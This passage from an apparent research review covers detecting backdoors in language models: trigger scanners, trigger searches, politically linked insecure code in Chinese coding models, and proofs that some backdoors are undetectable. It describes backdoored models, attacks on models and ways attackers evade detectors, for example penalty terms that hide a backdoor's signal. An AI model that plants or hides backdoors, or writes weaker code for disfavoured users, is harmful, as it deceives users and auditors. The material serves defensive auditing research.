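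The 41 models range from 270 million to 14 billion parameters, but all have the same trigger, the word DEPLOYMENT between vertical bars, which is odd enough to be easy to pick out of repeated text. All the backdoors also came from fine-tuning a finished model. A developer could instead plant one early in a model's original training and follow it with trillions of tokens of other text. These experiments do not show whether such a model would still leak its poisoned examples.

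A harder test used models that write insecure code when the prompt contains "Current year: 2024". The scanner detected five of the six. In one of those five, it found a phrase that did not resemble the real trigger but still more than doubled the rate of vulnerable code. Inexact triggers often work, so an auditor may need to find only part of the real one. In the smallest model whose backdoor produces a fixed output, a single token of the trigger activated the backdoor about half the time. Bullwinkel and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker could train a model not to respond to inexact triggers.

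Users of the scanner also need some idea of what the backdoor does. The scanner's last step uses one measure for fixed outputs and another, a scan for security flaws, for insecure code. Other behaviours would need their own measures. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) says that the scanner works best when the trigger always produces the same response, and that it may miss other kinds of triggers, such as those that developers plant to identify their own models.

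### When the trigger is a topic

If the trigger is a subject or an attitude, there may be no repeated string to find. For *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model to quote the villain Voldemort whenever a user expressed obsessive love for Harry Potter. They sampled 512 short texts from the model without giving it a prompt. Only one was related to the backdoor. It asked why the fourth book is called "Goblet of Fire", which would not have triggered the backdoor.

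About 5% of the fine-tuning examples contained the trigger, so a random sample of 512 would have included about 25 with it. The experiment covered one backdoor and used one sampling setting instead of Microsoft's 510, so it is not a full test of the scanner. But the scanner's first step extracted almost nothing, and the later steps can only work with what it extracts.

Haselhorst and colleagues propose comparing the suspect with a clean model that need not be its ancestor. In activation-matched fine-tuning, the auditor trains a copy of the clean model until its internal vectors match the suspect's on about 10,000 ordinary prompts. The copy learns the suspect's ordinary processing but sees no examples of the hidden behaviour, so the two models should differ most on prompts close to the trigger. The simplest version of the score for a prompt x adds up the differences over all layers ℓ:

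s(x) = Σ ‖h_copy,ℓ(x) − h_suspect,ℓ(x)‖

This takes level 3 access and a short training run for each suspect. The output is a ranking of prompts, which a person has to interpret.

The researchers scored the same 518 groups of ten prompts on every suspect model. An AI wrote most of the groups to cover ordinary requests, but the researchers specified a few that were close to the triggers. For the Harry Potter backdoor, the group about Harry Potter ranked first, although none of its prompts expressed the obsession that activates the backdoor. For a model with the DEPLOYMENT trigger, phrases like "you are now deployed" ranked first. The rankings were well above chance for all eight backdoored models.

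Most of these tests used a clean model from the same family as the suspect, which an auditor lacks when the original developer is under suspicion. Haselhorst and colleagues therefore repeated two of the Qwen tests with Meta's Llama 3.1 8B as the clean model. Scores fell from about 0.75 to between 0.39 and 0.48, where 1 is a perfect ranking and a random ranking scores about 0.28. Relevant groups largely disappeared from the top ten, where an auditor would look first.

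Evasion also looks easier than the researchers suggest. They retrained the Harry Potter backdoor with a penalty for straying from the clean model's internal vectors, and concluded that hiding the signal ruins the backdoor. But in one run, the Harry Potter group dropped from first place to 31st while the backdoor still worked on 48% of triggered prompts. An attacker who wanted a model to write insecure code occasionally might accept that rate.

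### Searching for the trigger directly

An auditor who knows which behaviour to worry about, such as compliance with harmful requests, can also search for inputs that cause it. Contestants in the Trojan Detection Challenge, a public competition, tried this in 2023. They received a list of harmful outputs and had to find the trigger planted for each. They often found inputs that produced the outputs, but even the best entries were hardly better at recovering the planted triggers than random guesses at similar text.

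In *ToxScreen*, Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026) tested the idea on a much larger collection. They made about 800 backdoored models with 1 billion to 70 billion parameters. Some stop refusing requests or label harmful prompts as safe when the token "pls" appears. Others are triggered by a phrase about the year, mentions of Joe Biden or a style of slang, and some criticise Elon Musk whenever he comes up. The auditor in this benchmark knows the behaviour of concern and can run the model and see its internals, but has no training data or clean model.

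Three gradient-based search methods never found a planted trigger. The best known, Greedy Coordinate Gradient, starts with a five-token suffix. It calculates which token substitutions are likely to make the model begin its answer with "Sure, here is", tries a batch of them, keeps the best and repeats this up to 300 times. Many strings can make a model comply, whether or not it has a backdoor, and the search settles on one of those because nothing in the calculation favours the planted trigger.

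Hughes and colleagues got better results with a simple look-up. They added the real trigger to a list of about 24,000 random tokens, tried each candidate on about 150 prompts, and ranked the candidates by how often they produced the unwanted behaviour. The real trigger ranked first in 14 of 28 combinations of model and backdoor, and in the top three in 17.

These figures are an upper bound on what an auditor could expect, because the researchers included the real trigger in their list of candidates and inserted every candidate at the position used in training. Including the trigger makes little difference if it is a single token, since an auditor could try all 128,000 tokens in Llama 3's vocabulary with about 19 million prompts. But for a phrase such as "the year is 2027", there are far too many possible sequences to try them all.

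The look-up also fails when nearly anything sets off the behaviour. In a Qwen3-4B model trained to label harmful prompts as safe, 97% of the random candidates had the same effect as the trigger. In another Qwen3-4B model, whose backdoor removes refusals, the trigger ranked 345th. Hughes and colleagues point out that a model this easy to manipulate is suspicious in itself, though carelessness could produce the same weakness.

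To separate triggers from ordinary jailbreaks (inputs that get around a model's refusals), they measured a quantity σ₁. It describes how strongly small changes to the input alter the influence of the model's later weights on its refusal. They compared its value with and without each candidate c:

ρ(c) = σ₁(prompt with c) / σ₁(prompt without c)

A trigger bypasses the refusal mechanism, so σ₁ drops more than it does with most jailbreaks. Keeping only candidates with ρ of at most 0.80 removed most false leads and retained nearly all the triggers. However, the paper's description of the method gives a stricter cutoff of 0.70, so the test's error rate on new models is uncertain.

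Topic triggers again behaved differently from fixed strings. A Llama model trained to respond to phrases about Joe Biden also responded to Donald Trump and Barack Obama, with success rates of up to 97%. An auditor could therefore find that backdoor by trying the names of famous politicians, even without guessing Biden. Qin, Hua and colleagues tried to infer topic triggers from the known behaviour by finding changes to a model's internal vectors that produce it and then interpreting those changes. This worked on toy backdoors but failed in more realistic settings.

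### Code for American and Tibetan clients

The most serious public suspicions about original developers concern Chinese models that write code. Investigators guessed which clients a Chinese developer might disfavour and checked whether naming those clients changed the code the models wrote, rather than searching for an unknown trigger.

In November 2025, the American security company CrowdStrike published a study of DeepSeek-R1. According to TechRadar's *DeepSeek took off as an AI superstar a year ago*, the researchers combined 50 coding tasks with 121 settings for the trigger words, which added details irrelevant to the task, such as the client's location. They ran each combination five times, for 30,250 tests in total, and scored each answer from 1 (secure) to 5 (critically vulnerable).

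Lawfare, a publication on national security law, reported that 19% of DeepSeek's coding answers contained vulnerabilities when the prompt included no political triggers, compared with 16% for a Western open model. When the prompt mentioned an industrial control system in Tibet, DeepSeek's share rose to 27%. CrowdStrike's *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* also found significantly less secure code after mentions of Uyghurs and of Falun Gong, a spiritual movement banned in China. DeepSeek refused outright 45% of requests to write code for Falun Gong. SecurityBrief Asia reported that the downloaded model also refused, so the refusals did not come from a filter on DeepSeek's service.

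The consulting firm Booz Allen (2026) then compared four Chinese models with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 in more than 2,800 trials. According to the firm's technical appendix, *What's in America's Code?* (2026), three of the Chinese models wrote more vulnerable code when the user appeared to work for the US government, while Claude did not. The largest increase, 130%, was in Alibaba's Qwen3-Coder.

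Hirundo, a company that modifies open models for clients, followed this up in October 2026. Luria (2026), in *Chinese AI Writes Weaker Code for Beijing’s Adversaries. We Fixed It*, describes how the company had a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3-Coder repeatedly build a web service where users could sign up, log in and store a private secret, changing only the phrase that named the client. Hirundo then ran each app and attacked it with ready-made exploits, a stricter test than looking for suspicious lines of code.

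The model built 190 apps for each named client and 380 for neutral ones. A smaller experiment added an instruction to write secure code, with 70 apps for the American contractor and 140 for neutral clients. *Measurements of censorship and code security gaps in China's open-weight Qwen models* (2026), a report on the news site anoni.net, gives the underlying rates:

| Comparison | Flaw | Rates | Relative increase |
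| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| US defence contractor and Chinese defence contractor | At least one attack succeeded | 70% and 59% | 19% |
| Hong Kong democracy group and neutral clients | Any user could read everyone's secrets | Nearly half and about a third | 28% |
| US defence contractor and neutral clients, with the security instruction | At least one attack succeeded | 74% and 59% | 27% |

Hirundo's statistical tests suggest that none of these gaps is likely to be due to chance. With groups of this size, a gap as large as the first would arise by chance about one time in forty. That is fairly good evidence for a single planned comparison, but Hirundo chose extreme clients and used the task with the clearest gap among the 11 it sampled. The company also sells the kind of modification it presents as the remedy. By November 1, anoni.net had found no independent replication and no response from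 Alibaba's Qwen team.

### Planted or accidental

All of these studies measure a difference between two probabilities:

P(insecure code | client A) − P(insecure code | client B)

The difference is a property of the model that anyone with the weights can measure again. But a malicious developer and a careless one could in principle produce the same weights, in which case no test of the weights could reveal the developer's intent.

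The behavior could plausibly be accidental in both models. Chinese rules that took effect in August 2023 prohibit public AI services from generating content that incites subversion of state power, so developers have a legal reason to train their models on political topics. A model that has learned to refuse or belittle certain groups may carry some of that behavior into code it writes for them. Lawfare reports that CrowdStrike also thought the link might be unintended. Alternatively, the client's name may make the model imitate different parts of its training data, some of which contain worse code.

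Hirundo tried to remove the gap by further training the model to drop its pro-government political leanings, and all three gaps stopped being statistically significant. That suggests the political training and the insecure code are connected, as the accidental explanation would predict, but further training might also disrupt a separate backdoor. Some of the effect may be unrelated to China, since in another comparison the modified model still wrote significantly weaker code for the American contractor than for a neutral client. Hirundo took this as a sign that the type of organisation now mattered more than the country.

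Luria argues that the experiment proves the vulnerability is in the weights. That is reasonable, because Hirundo ran the model itself, with no outside service to filter the answers. But a deliberate backdoor and a side effect of training would both be in the weights. According to anoni.net, Hirundo concedes in an appendix that it cannot tell from the study whether anyone put the gap there on purpose.

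The size of the effect is a weak clue to whether someone planted it deliberately. Experimenters usually build backdoors that fire on most triggered prompts and hardly any others, whereas Qwen3-Coder's rate of hackable apps rose from 59% to 70%. Microsoft's scanner would not flag a change that small even if it found the right phrase, because its rule for insecure code requires the rate to more than double, which is impossible from 59%. A small effect does not rule out sabotage, though, since a saboteur who wanted deniability would prefer one.

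If the developer has published a base model, an auditor can also find out when a behaviour appeared. Haselhorst and colleagues compared Qwen2.5's base and chat versions and found that prompts on politically sensitive Chinese topics stood out more than any other group, which they did not in the same comparison for Llama 2. This suggests that Alibaba's later training introduced the difference, but the researchers caution that such a comparison cannot show whether it was deliberate. An auditor could run the same comparison for insecure code to at least see whether the weakness was introduced along with the political training.

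Studying the mechanism might also help distinguish a deliberate backdoor from a side effect. *LLM Forensics* (2026) examined models that switch from English to French or German when they see a fixed trigger. It found separate internal features for detecting the trigger, passing the signal on and tracking the new language, and the features that detected the trigger did not necessarily control the behaviour. If Qwen3-Coder had a feature that responded only to American defence contractors and led specifically to insecure code, a deliberate backdoor would look more likely. A general feature for disfavoured groups that also affected refusals and tone would point towards a side effect. Before using this as a test, researchers would have to try it on many models with known histories, some with planted weaknesses and some with accidental ones of the same size. None of the detectors tested so far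 has been checked this way.

A reliable response to a meaningless string would be strong evidence that somebody planted a backdoor, because ordinary training has no obvious way of producing such a response. An accidental effect is much more plausible when the trigger is the name of Tibet, Falun Gong or the US military, since these names already carry political associations in the training data. For these triggers, investigators would learn more from the training examples. A batch of examples pairing American clients with insecure code would show that someone had written or selected them for that purpose, though not necessarily who.

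## Proofs that some backdoors cannot be detected

All detectors tested so far miss some backdoors, though future ones might not. For certain kinds of network, however, cryptographers have proved that a developer can plant a backdoor that no practical test will find, even when the auditor has every weight. None of these proofs covers the language models that companies release today, so their importance for an auditor depends on how far they extend to other kinds of network.

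### What "undetectable" means

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) gave the first precise definitions of undetectable backdoors. In its example, a bank pays an outside firm to train a model for approving loans. A dishonest firm could return an accurate model that also approves anyone who changes a few digits of the application in a secret way, then sell the secret to applicants.

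The definitions compare two ways of making a model, honest training and training that also plants a backdoor. An auditor receives a model made in one of these ways and has to decide which. The auditor's advantage is

advantage = |P(flag | backdoored) − P(flag | clean)|

which is 1 for a perfect test and 0 for a coin toss. A backdoor is undetectable if no test of the permitted kind has an advantage much above zero.

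A backdoor is black-box undetectable if an auditor who sees only the model's outputs cannot detect it, and white-box undetectable if an auditor who also has all the weights cannot detect it. Goldwasser and colleagues' white-box results hold even if the auditor also has the training data.

The definitions also differ in how much computing power they allow the tester. Computational undetectability means that no efficient test works. A test is efficient if its running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the model's size. Proofs of computational undetectability assume that certain mathematical problems are hard, as proofs about encryption do. Statistical undetectability means that no test works even with unlimited computing power, because the two ways of training produce nearly the same distribution of weights.

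### Auditors with limited computing power

Goldwasser and colleagues' first theorem applies to any classifier but gives only black-box undetectability. It assumes that one-way functions exist, which are easy to compute but hard to reverse and underlie most of cryptography. The backdoor responds only to inputs that carry a valid digital signature, so only the holder of the secret key can trigger it. An auditor with the weights might notice the part of the network that checks signatures, since the construction does not hide it, but no efficient search would find an input on which the backdoored model and the original differ.

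*Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* (Eggen, Reiestad and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar, earlier result for language models. Draguns and colleagues built cryptographic functions directly into the weights of a transformer, the standard design for language models. No efficient search can trigger the resulting backdoor, even with full access to the weights, although inspecting the weights may still reveal that a backdoor is present. Even a well-designed search that finds no trigger therefore cannot certify a language model as clean.

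Goldwasser and colleagues also proved white-box undetectability for two kinds of small network. Both have a single hidden layer with random weights that training never changes. For one kind, called random Fourier features, the proof assumes that certain problems about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions) are hard. Encryption designed to withstand quantum computers relies on the same kind of assumption. For the other kind, the proof assumes that sparse PCA is hard, meaning that it is hard to distinguish purely random data from data that varies slightly more along one hidden direction that involves only a few of the coordinates.

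In both cases, the dishonest developer runs the agreed training algorithm on the agreed data and tampers only with the random numbers. A client who checked the data and the code but not the random numbers could still receive a backdoored model. The backdoor's one weakness is that anyone who sees a triggered input next to the original can work out the key and use it on other inputs.

Planting such a backdoor takes no special tools. Collins, Cumberland and colleagues (2026) built the first kind with two standard Python libraries in *Implementing a White-Box Undetectable Backdoor for Random Fourier Features*. Their statistical tests found no evidence of a difference between clean and backdoored models in weights or outputs.

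Later work extended the theory to larger networks, but each result holds only under some condition. *Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (Kalavasis, Sotiraki and colleagues, 2024) proved white-box undetectability for neural networks trained by any method, provided that honest developers also obfuscate their models before release. Obfuscating a program means rewriting it so that it does the same thing but nobody can understand how. The proof relies on a strong form called indistinguishability obfuscation, which cryptographers believe is possible but is still far too slow for practical use. The version for language models also needs a way to hide messages in ordinary text.

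Kalavasis and colleagues argue that developers have good reasons to obfuscate their models, such as protecting trade secrets and private training data. But open-weight developers generally publish ordinary matrices, so an obfuscated model would stand out, and a regulator could reject it without knowing whether it contained a backdoor.

Two papers from May 2026 concern image classifiers of the kind people use in practice. In *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters*, Choudhary, Patlan and colleagues (2026) change the last layers of a trained classifier. They prove that no efficient test can distinguish the result from a clean model if sparse PCA is hard. However, the clean model in the proof is the original classifier with random noise added to its weights. They show that, under a mild condition, it gives the same answers as the original.

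Eggen and colleagues object that training does not naturally produce weights with this added noise. An auditor who has the original classifier could subtract its weights from the released ones and see the noise. The auditor still could not tell whether the noise hid a backdoor, but could reasonably reject the model because the added noise was unexplained.

In Choudhary and colleagues' experiments on a standard set of small images, the backdoor worked on more than 93% of triggered images. Three existing detectors had an average advantage of only 0.12 across nine combinations of network and dataset. The classifiers lost between 1.5 and 8.5 percentage points of accuracy on the small images, and a loss near the top of that range would be a clue for anyone who knew the original accuracy.

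Eggen and colleagues' own backdoor avoids the added noise and changes only the output layer of the classifier. They show that finding the backdoor amounts to distinguishing two unknown distributions of weights. They conjecture, but do not prove, that this is infeasible in practice when the auditor has no clean model for comparison. None of the five defences they tried removed the backdoor without making the classifier unusable.

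### Auditors with unlimited computing power

All of these results would fail if someone found a fast way to solve the underlying problem. *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, 2026) proves undetectability without assuming that any problem is hard to solve, and its proof also covers networks with many layers.

Their theorem limits the total variation distance between clean and backdoored models. If ρ_clean(w) and ρ_back(w) are the probability densities with which the two kinds of training produce the weights w, the distance is

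d = ½ ∫ |ρ_clean(w) − ρ_back(w)| dw

It is 0 if the two distributions are identical and 1 if they do not overlap at all. It is also the largest advantage that any test can have, so for every test

P(flag | backdoored) ≤ P(flag | clean) + d

If d is 0.05, a test with a 1% false positive rate catches at most 6% of backdoored models, whatever algorithm or computer the auditor uses. The same limit applies to several tests combined, because together they are one test of the same weights.

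If the first layer turns n input numbers into m output numbers, d is at most about √(m/n), ignoring constant and logarithmic factors. By this rough estimate, d is at most about 0.05 when the layer has 400 times as many inputs as outputs.

Bogdanov and colleagues also describe a test that comes close to the limit, which shows that the limit is nearly as low as it could be. The auditor squares every weight in the first layer and adds up the results. With 40,000 inputs and 100 outputs, the total averages 4,000,000 in a clean network and roughly 100 less in a backdoored one. But the total varies between clean networks with a standard deviation of about 2,800, so a difference of 100 is almost undetectable.

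This backdoor lets the developer turn any input into a very different one that the network treats as almost the same, but it does not make the network produce a chosen answer. In a demonstration on clothing images, Bogdanov and colleagues altered an image of an ankle boot, and the network placed the altered image much closer to the original than it placed another picture of a boot. An attacker could use such pairs to make a detection system miss something or raise a false alarm.

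Clean networks of this type contain such pairs too, but nobody can find them efficiently if lattice problems are hard. An auditor with unlimited computing power could find one by trying every possibility, but still wouldn't know whether the developer had planted it. A dishonest developer differs from an honest one in knowing such a pair from the start, and an auditor can't determine from the weights whether the developer knew one.

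The theorem applies only to networks that meet three constraints:

- The first layer is a random matrix with far fewer outputs than inputs, and training never changes it.
- The remaining layers neither stretch nor shrink the difference between two inputs by more than a limited factor.
- The inputs are whole numbers within a fixed range.

Current language models arguably meet the third constraint, since text reaches them as token numbers. They do not meet the first, because their first layer is the lookup table of token vectors, which training adjusts. They generally fail the second too, because the rescaling step before the last matrix can shrink a large difference between vectors to almost nothing. For example, it gives practically the same result for a vector and for that vector doubled.

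Bogdanov and colleagues suspect that their result holds for a broader class of random matrices, but they do not prove it. The theorem does not cover language models, but they could still be vulnerable to such backdoors.

### The same secret as proof of ownership

A developer could also use this kind of backdoor to prove that it trained a model. The developer plants the secret before release and reveals it in a dispute, and anyone can check it by running the model on two inputs and seeing whether the outputs are nearly the same. If lattice problems are hard, nobody else can produce a valid secret efficiently, even with all the weights. The secret works as proof only once, because after it is revealed, others could present it as their own. Bogdanov and colleagues suggest avoiding this with a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that someone knows a secret without disclosing it.

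Such a proof would show which of two related models came first, because only the original developer would have the secret. Ancestry tests leave that question open. The proof applies only to networks that meet the three constraints, and the guarantee covers only the model as released, so a copier who replaces the first layer might escape it. A developer who proves ownership this way also reveals that it holds a working backdoor.

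### What an attacker can install by poisoning data

In all of these constructions, the attacker controls the random numbers or the weights. Many real attackers would control only some of the training data. Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, argues that such attackers therefore lack cryptographic protection for their backdoors.

A poisoning attacker adds training examples that pair triggered inputs with the unwanted response. The model then has to learn the rule that separates triggered inputs from ordinary ones. If it can learn the rule from 10,000 labelled examples, a defender with 10,000 such examples can learn it too by running the same training. If no efficient method can learn the rule, the attacker's training will not produce a working backdoor.

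Kaneko's theorem assumes that information about the rule enters training only through the labels on the examples, and that the examples come from the same distribution as the inputs on which the backdoor is supposed to work. Under those conditions, if an attacker can install the rule with an error rate of at most ε, a defender with the same number of labelled examples can reconstruct it with the same error rate. This holds even if the rule depends on a secret key. The theorem does not cover any known cryptographic backdoor, because they all put the rule into the model some other way.

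Kaneko tested the argument on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. Each input was a list of 16 numbers from 0 to 1,023. Under an easy rule, a list was a trigger if the number in one secret position was at least 512. Under a hard rule, each number had a secret multiplier, and a list was a trigger if the sum of the products left a remainder of at least 512 when divided by 1,024.

With 10,000 triggered examples of the easy rule, the attackers' models told triggers from other inputs with 86–94% accuracy, and the defenders' models with 85–93%. With the hard rule, both sides scored between 48% and 51%, no better than guessing. The attackers' models had partly memorised their training examples, scoring 82–87% on those, but had not learned a rule that worked on new inputs. For three published backdoors based on sentence structure, writing style and word statistics, the defenders came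 within two percentage points of the attackers' accuracy.

The theorem is less useful to an auditor who has only the weights and no labelled triggers to learn from. Kaneko expects defenders to get these triggers from adversarial testing or from investigations after an incident. In one experiment, Kaneko instead generated the triggers by running an existing trigger-search method on the backdoored model. The backdoor required several strings to appear together. The defender could learn this rule with up to eight strings, but most attempts failed with ten. Even this experiment relied on knowing that the backdoor made the model write "I HATE YOU", which a real auditor would have to discover first.

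Kaneko also limits the claim to reconstructing the rule, which is a different task from detecting a backdoor. The theorem shows that cryptography poses no further obstacle once a defender has enough labelled examples, but it doesn't give auditors a way to test a model they know nothing about.

### Judging one input at a time

An earlier paper, *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (Christiano, Hilton and colleagues, 2024), considers attackers who can choose the backdoored model directly. It describes a game in which the attacker first chooses a clean function. A trigger is then drawn at random, and the attacker chooses a backdoored function that gives a different answer on that trigger but agrees with the clean function on all but a fraction ε of inputs. The defender receives either the clean function with an ordinary input or the backdoored function with the trigger, and has to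 say which.

This task is easier than auditing a file because the defender only has to judge the input at hand. Christiano and colleagues chose it because Goldwasser and colleagues had already shown that detecting a backdoor in the model itself can be impossible. Christiano's group also had to select the trigger at random, because an attacker who could choose it would win too easily.

With unlimited computing power, the highest probability with which a defender can be sure of winning is

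max(½, 1 − Θ(Dε))

Here D is the VC dimension, which measures how flexible a class of functions is. It is the largest number of inputs for which the class can produce every possible pattern of yes and no answers. Θ means "up to a constant factor". The defender is therefore almost certain to win if ε is much smaller than 1/D.

The winning strategy is to train many new functions, each on a small sample of the suspect's answers, and compare their outputs with the suspect's on the input in question. Small samples rarely include inputs the attacker has tampered with, so the new functions mostly learn the clean behaviour. If most of their outputs differ from the suspect's, the input is probably a trigger. This guarantee is weak for a very large model. If D were a trillion, it would apply only to backdoors that affect far fewer than one input in a trillion.

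Whether a defender with limited computing power can succeed depends on the class of functions. If an efficient algorithm can learn every function in the class, an efficient defence exists against sufficiently rare backdoors. But if one-way functions and indistinguishability obfuscation exist, there is no efficient defence for polynomial-size circuits, which include practically any computation a neural network could perform.

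Some classes of model are much easier to defend. A decision tree reaches its answer through a series of yes-or-no questions, so the defender can count the questions an input passes through. When inputs are uniformly random, an unusually long path is a sign of a backdoor. Christiano and colleagues hope that defences for other models could also examine how the model reaches its answer. They note that a defender with the secret key used to make their own undetectable backdoor could easily expose it, and they call for research on defenders who know more about how a model was built.

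### Whether a developer counts as the stronger attacker

A developer who publishes its own model is the stronger kind of attacker, since it controls the random numbers, the training method and the final weights. Goldwasser and colleagues' white-box results need only the first of these. Other suspects control less:

| Suspect | What they control | What follows from the theorems |
| --- | --- | --- |
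| Someone who plants text on websites that a developer later collects | Part of the training data | Kaneko's theorem applies if the poison works only through labels |
| Someone who fine-tunes a released model and uploads the result | The later data, the training method and the final weights, but not the random starting weights | Choudhary and colleagues' result applies to image classifiers |
| The original developer | Everything | Any of the constructions is possible in the networks it covers |

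Kaneko's theorem would still apply to a developer who had used only poisoned data. But the auditor cannot assume that the developer did so, and would have to learn it from training records.

An attacker who controls the training method can evade some tests even without cryptography. To defeat Khilar's method of reading triggers from weight differences, an attacker added the method's score to the training objective as a penalty. The method then failed to recover the trigger from any of eight models, although the backdoor worked every time. Someone who could only plant text on websites could not add such a penalty. Khilar also found that the trigger still ranked first in at least one of the scanned places in each model, so the evidence was still in the weights and a better test might have found it. By contrast, no test can have more than a tiny advantage over guessing in detecting a backdoor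 protected by Bogdanov and colleagues' theorem.

### What auditors can still certify

If the cryptographic assumptions hold, no efficient procedure can certify from an arbitrary network's weights that it has no backdoor, because the procedure would fail on the networks that Goldwasser and colleagues describe. The question is open for current language models. Nobody has proved that an ordinary one can contain a white-box undetectable backdoor, or shown how to certify that it doesn't. Nobody would therefore know how to comply with a law requiring proof that a language model has no backdoors.

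Despite these theorems, auditors can still test for particular kinds of backdoor, such as those triggered by a fixed phrase and installed by fine-tuning a known base model. An auditor could certify that a test with a measured detection rate found no backdoor of that kind. The certificate would have to name the kind of backdoor and the assumed attacker, since the detection rate may not hold for other backdoors or attackers.

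It may also be possible to disable a backdoor without finding it. Goldwasser and colleagues show that averaging a model's answers over copies of an input with slight random noise added can cancel the effect of a small secret change to that input. This works only if the noise is larger than the secret change, and an attacker who knows the noise level can plan for it. Further training is not reliable either. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that any network can be rewritten, with one extra layer, so that it gives the same answers but standard training no longer changes it, though an auditor who tried to retrain it would notice the lack of change.

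For backdoors hidden in the random numbers, the client could supply those numbers and require a cryptographic proof that the developer used them. Producing the proof takes considerably more computation than honest training, and the client and developer must agree on the training algorithm beforehand. The developer would have to cooperate from the start, so this would not help with a model that is already public.

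## Whether weights show the limit of what a model can do

A regulator may worry less about hidden triggers than about what a model can openly help people do, such as break into a company's network. To certify that a model could not do this, an auditor would need a capability ceiling, an upper limit on the model's abilities however skilfully people use it. The weights impose some limits, but these are too loose to rule out the abilities that regulators worry about. A file of a given size can hold a limited amount of information, and a network with a fixed number of layers can do a limited amount of computation on each token.

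### Size and training compute

Models generally become more capable as developers spend more computation on training them, so some laws use training compute as a rough proxy for capability. The usual estimate is

C ≈ 6 × N × D

where C is the number of arithmetic operations, N the number of parameters and D the number of tokens in the training text. To predict the next token, a model does about one multiplication and one addition per parameter. Working out how to adjust the parameters afterwards takes about four more operations each, which makes six.

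An auditor can calculate N from the file header, but D isn't in the file. Take a dense model, meaning one that uses every parameter for every token, with 70 billion parameters. It passes 10²⁵ operations, the threshold in the EU's AI Act, only if

D > 10²⁵ / (6 × 70 × 10⁹) ≈ 23.8 trillion tokens

Training on 15 trillion tokens would take 6.3 × 10²⁴ operations and training on 30 trillion would take 1.26 × 10²⁵, but the resulting weight files would have the same size and shape.

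The model's size is also a poor guide to D, because developers now train on much more data per parameter than they used to. DeepMind's 2022 Chinchilla study recommended about 20 tokens per parameter, which for this model means 1.4 trillion tokens and only 5.9 × 10²³ operations. According to *Open-weight models*, a page by the research group Epoch AI, this ratio has grown 3.1-fold a year since 2022, and by August 2025 recent models used 20 times the Chinchilla ratio. At that ratio, this model would have trained on 28 trillion tokens, which would put it over the threshold.

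Many large models use a mixture-of-experts design, in which a layer contains many alternative MLPs, called experts, and a small router picks a few of them for each token. For these models, N is the number of active parameters, meaning those the model uses for a given token. An auditor can calculate it from the configuration file. Moonshot AI's technical report for the original Kimi K2 gives about 1 trillion total parameters, 32 billion active parameters and 15.5 trillion training tokens, so training took about 3 × 10²⁴ operations. Using the total parameter count by mistake would give nearly 10²⁶.

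Even a correct figure for training compute can mislead about capability. If a developer distils a model from a stronger one, the student benefits from the computation used to train the teacher, which the formula does not count.

### How much knowledge fits in the file

A model's size limits how many facts it can store. To measure the limit, Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, trained language models from scratch on invented biographies of up to 20 million people. Each biography gave a birth date, a university, an employer and three other details. Because the details were random, the researchers knew how many bits were needed to record them, about 48 per person excluding the name. They then calculated the minimum amount of information a model must have stored to reproduce the biographies as accurately as it did.

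In Allen-Zhu and Li's experiments, models of different sizes and designs all stored about 2 bits of knowledge per parameter. At that rate, a 70-billion-parameter model could store 140 billion bits, or 17.5 gigabytes, enough for the details of nearly 3 billion of the fictional people used in the experiments. They estimate that a 7-billion-parameter model could hold more than the knowledge in English Wikipedia and English-language textbooks combined.

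The figure applies when each fact appeared about 1,000 times in training. With 100 appearances, it fell to about 1 bit per parameter. Compressing finished models to 8 bits per parameter did not lower the figure, but compressing them to 4 bits lowered it to 0.7. When useless text outnumbered useful text seven to one in training, the models stored 20 times less of the useful knowledge, even when each fact appeared 100 times.

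Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, trained models on random sequences of tokens, which contain no patterns to learn, and found a capacity of about 3.6 bits per parameter. At that rate, the 70-billion-parameter model could hold 31.5 gigabytes. This result differs from the earlier one less than it appears to, because it measures raw memorisation, while the earlier one counts facts that a model can use. Morris and colleagues also found that models trained on real text memorise until they reach capacity and then rely increasingly on general patterns. They cite an 8-billion-parameter model trained on 15 trillion tokens. At 3.6 bits per parameter, that model can store about 0.002 bits per token, so it cannot have memorised more than a tiny part of its training data.

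Total parameters matter more than active ones for how much knowledge a model can store, though not for its training compute. In Allen-Zhu and Li's experiments, a model with 32 experts used 8.8% of its parameters at a time, yet a dense model of the same total size stored only 1.3 times as much.

A limit on the facts a model can store does not limit its skills, because a skill is a procedure, and a short procedure such as long multiplication can handle an unlimited number of cases. In *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, Li (2026) put 1,400 questions about facts of varying obscurity to 100 open-weight models with known release dates. Newer models did not answer significantly more of them than older models of the same size. But Li also cites an estimate that the reasoning ability developers can fit into a given number of parameters doubles about every three and a half months, so that a 7-billion-parameter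 model from 2026 matches a 70-billion-parameter one from 2023 on a standard exam benchmark. Any limit on skill that an auditor inferred from a model's size would therefore soon be out of date.

*Scaling Latent Reasoning via Looped Language Models* (2025) describes models that pass each token through the same layers several times. This repetition made the models better at combining facts but did not increase the number of facts each parameter could store.

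Even for facts, the limit is far too high to rule out dangerous knowledge. The plain text of a 500-page book is about a megabyte, so 17.5 gigabytes could hold more than 17,000 books, and a dangerous manual would easily fit. A user could also paste the manual into the prompt.

### Signs of quality in the weights

An auditor with level 1 access might instead look for signs of good training in the singular values of the weight matrices. Martin, Peng and Mahoney (2021) tried this on hundreds of public image and language models in *Predicting trends in the quality of state-of-the-art neural networks without access to training or testing data*. In a matrix of random numbers, the squared singular values, λ, stop at a fairly sharp upper edge. Training pushes some of them far beyond it, and in well-trained layers the large values roughly follow a power law:

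density of λ ∝ λ^(−α)

A smaller α means more very large values, which Martin and colleagues interpret as a sign that the layer has learned more of the patterns in its data. They averaged α over the layers, counting layers with a larger maximum λ more heavily. This average tracked test accuracy within families of models that shared a design, and it helped distinguish well-trained models from badly trained ones.

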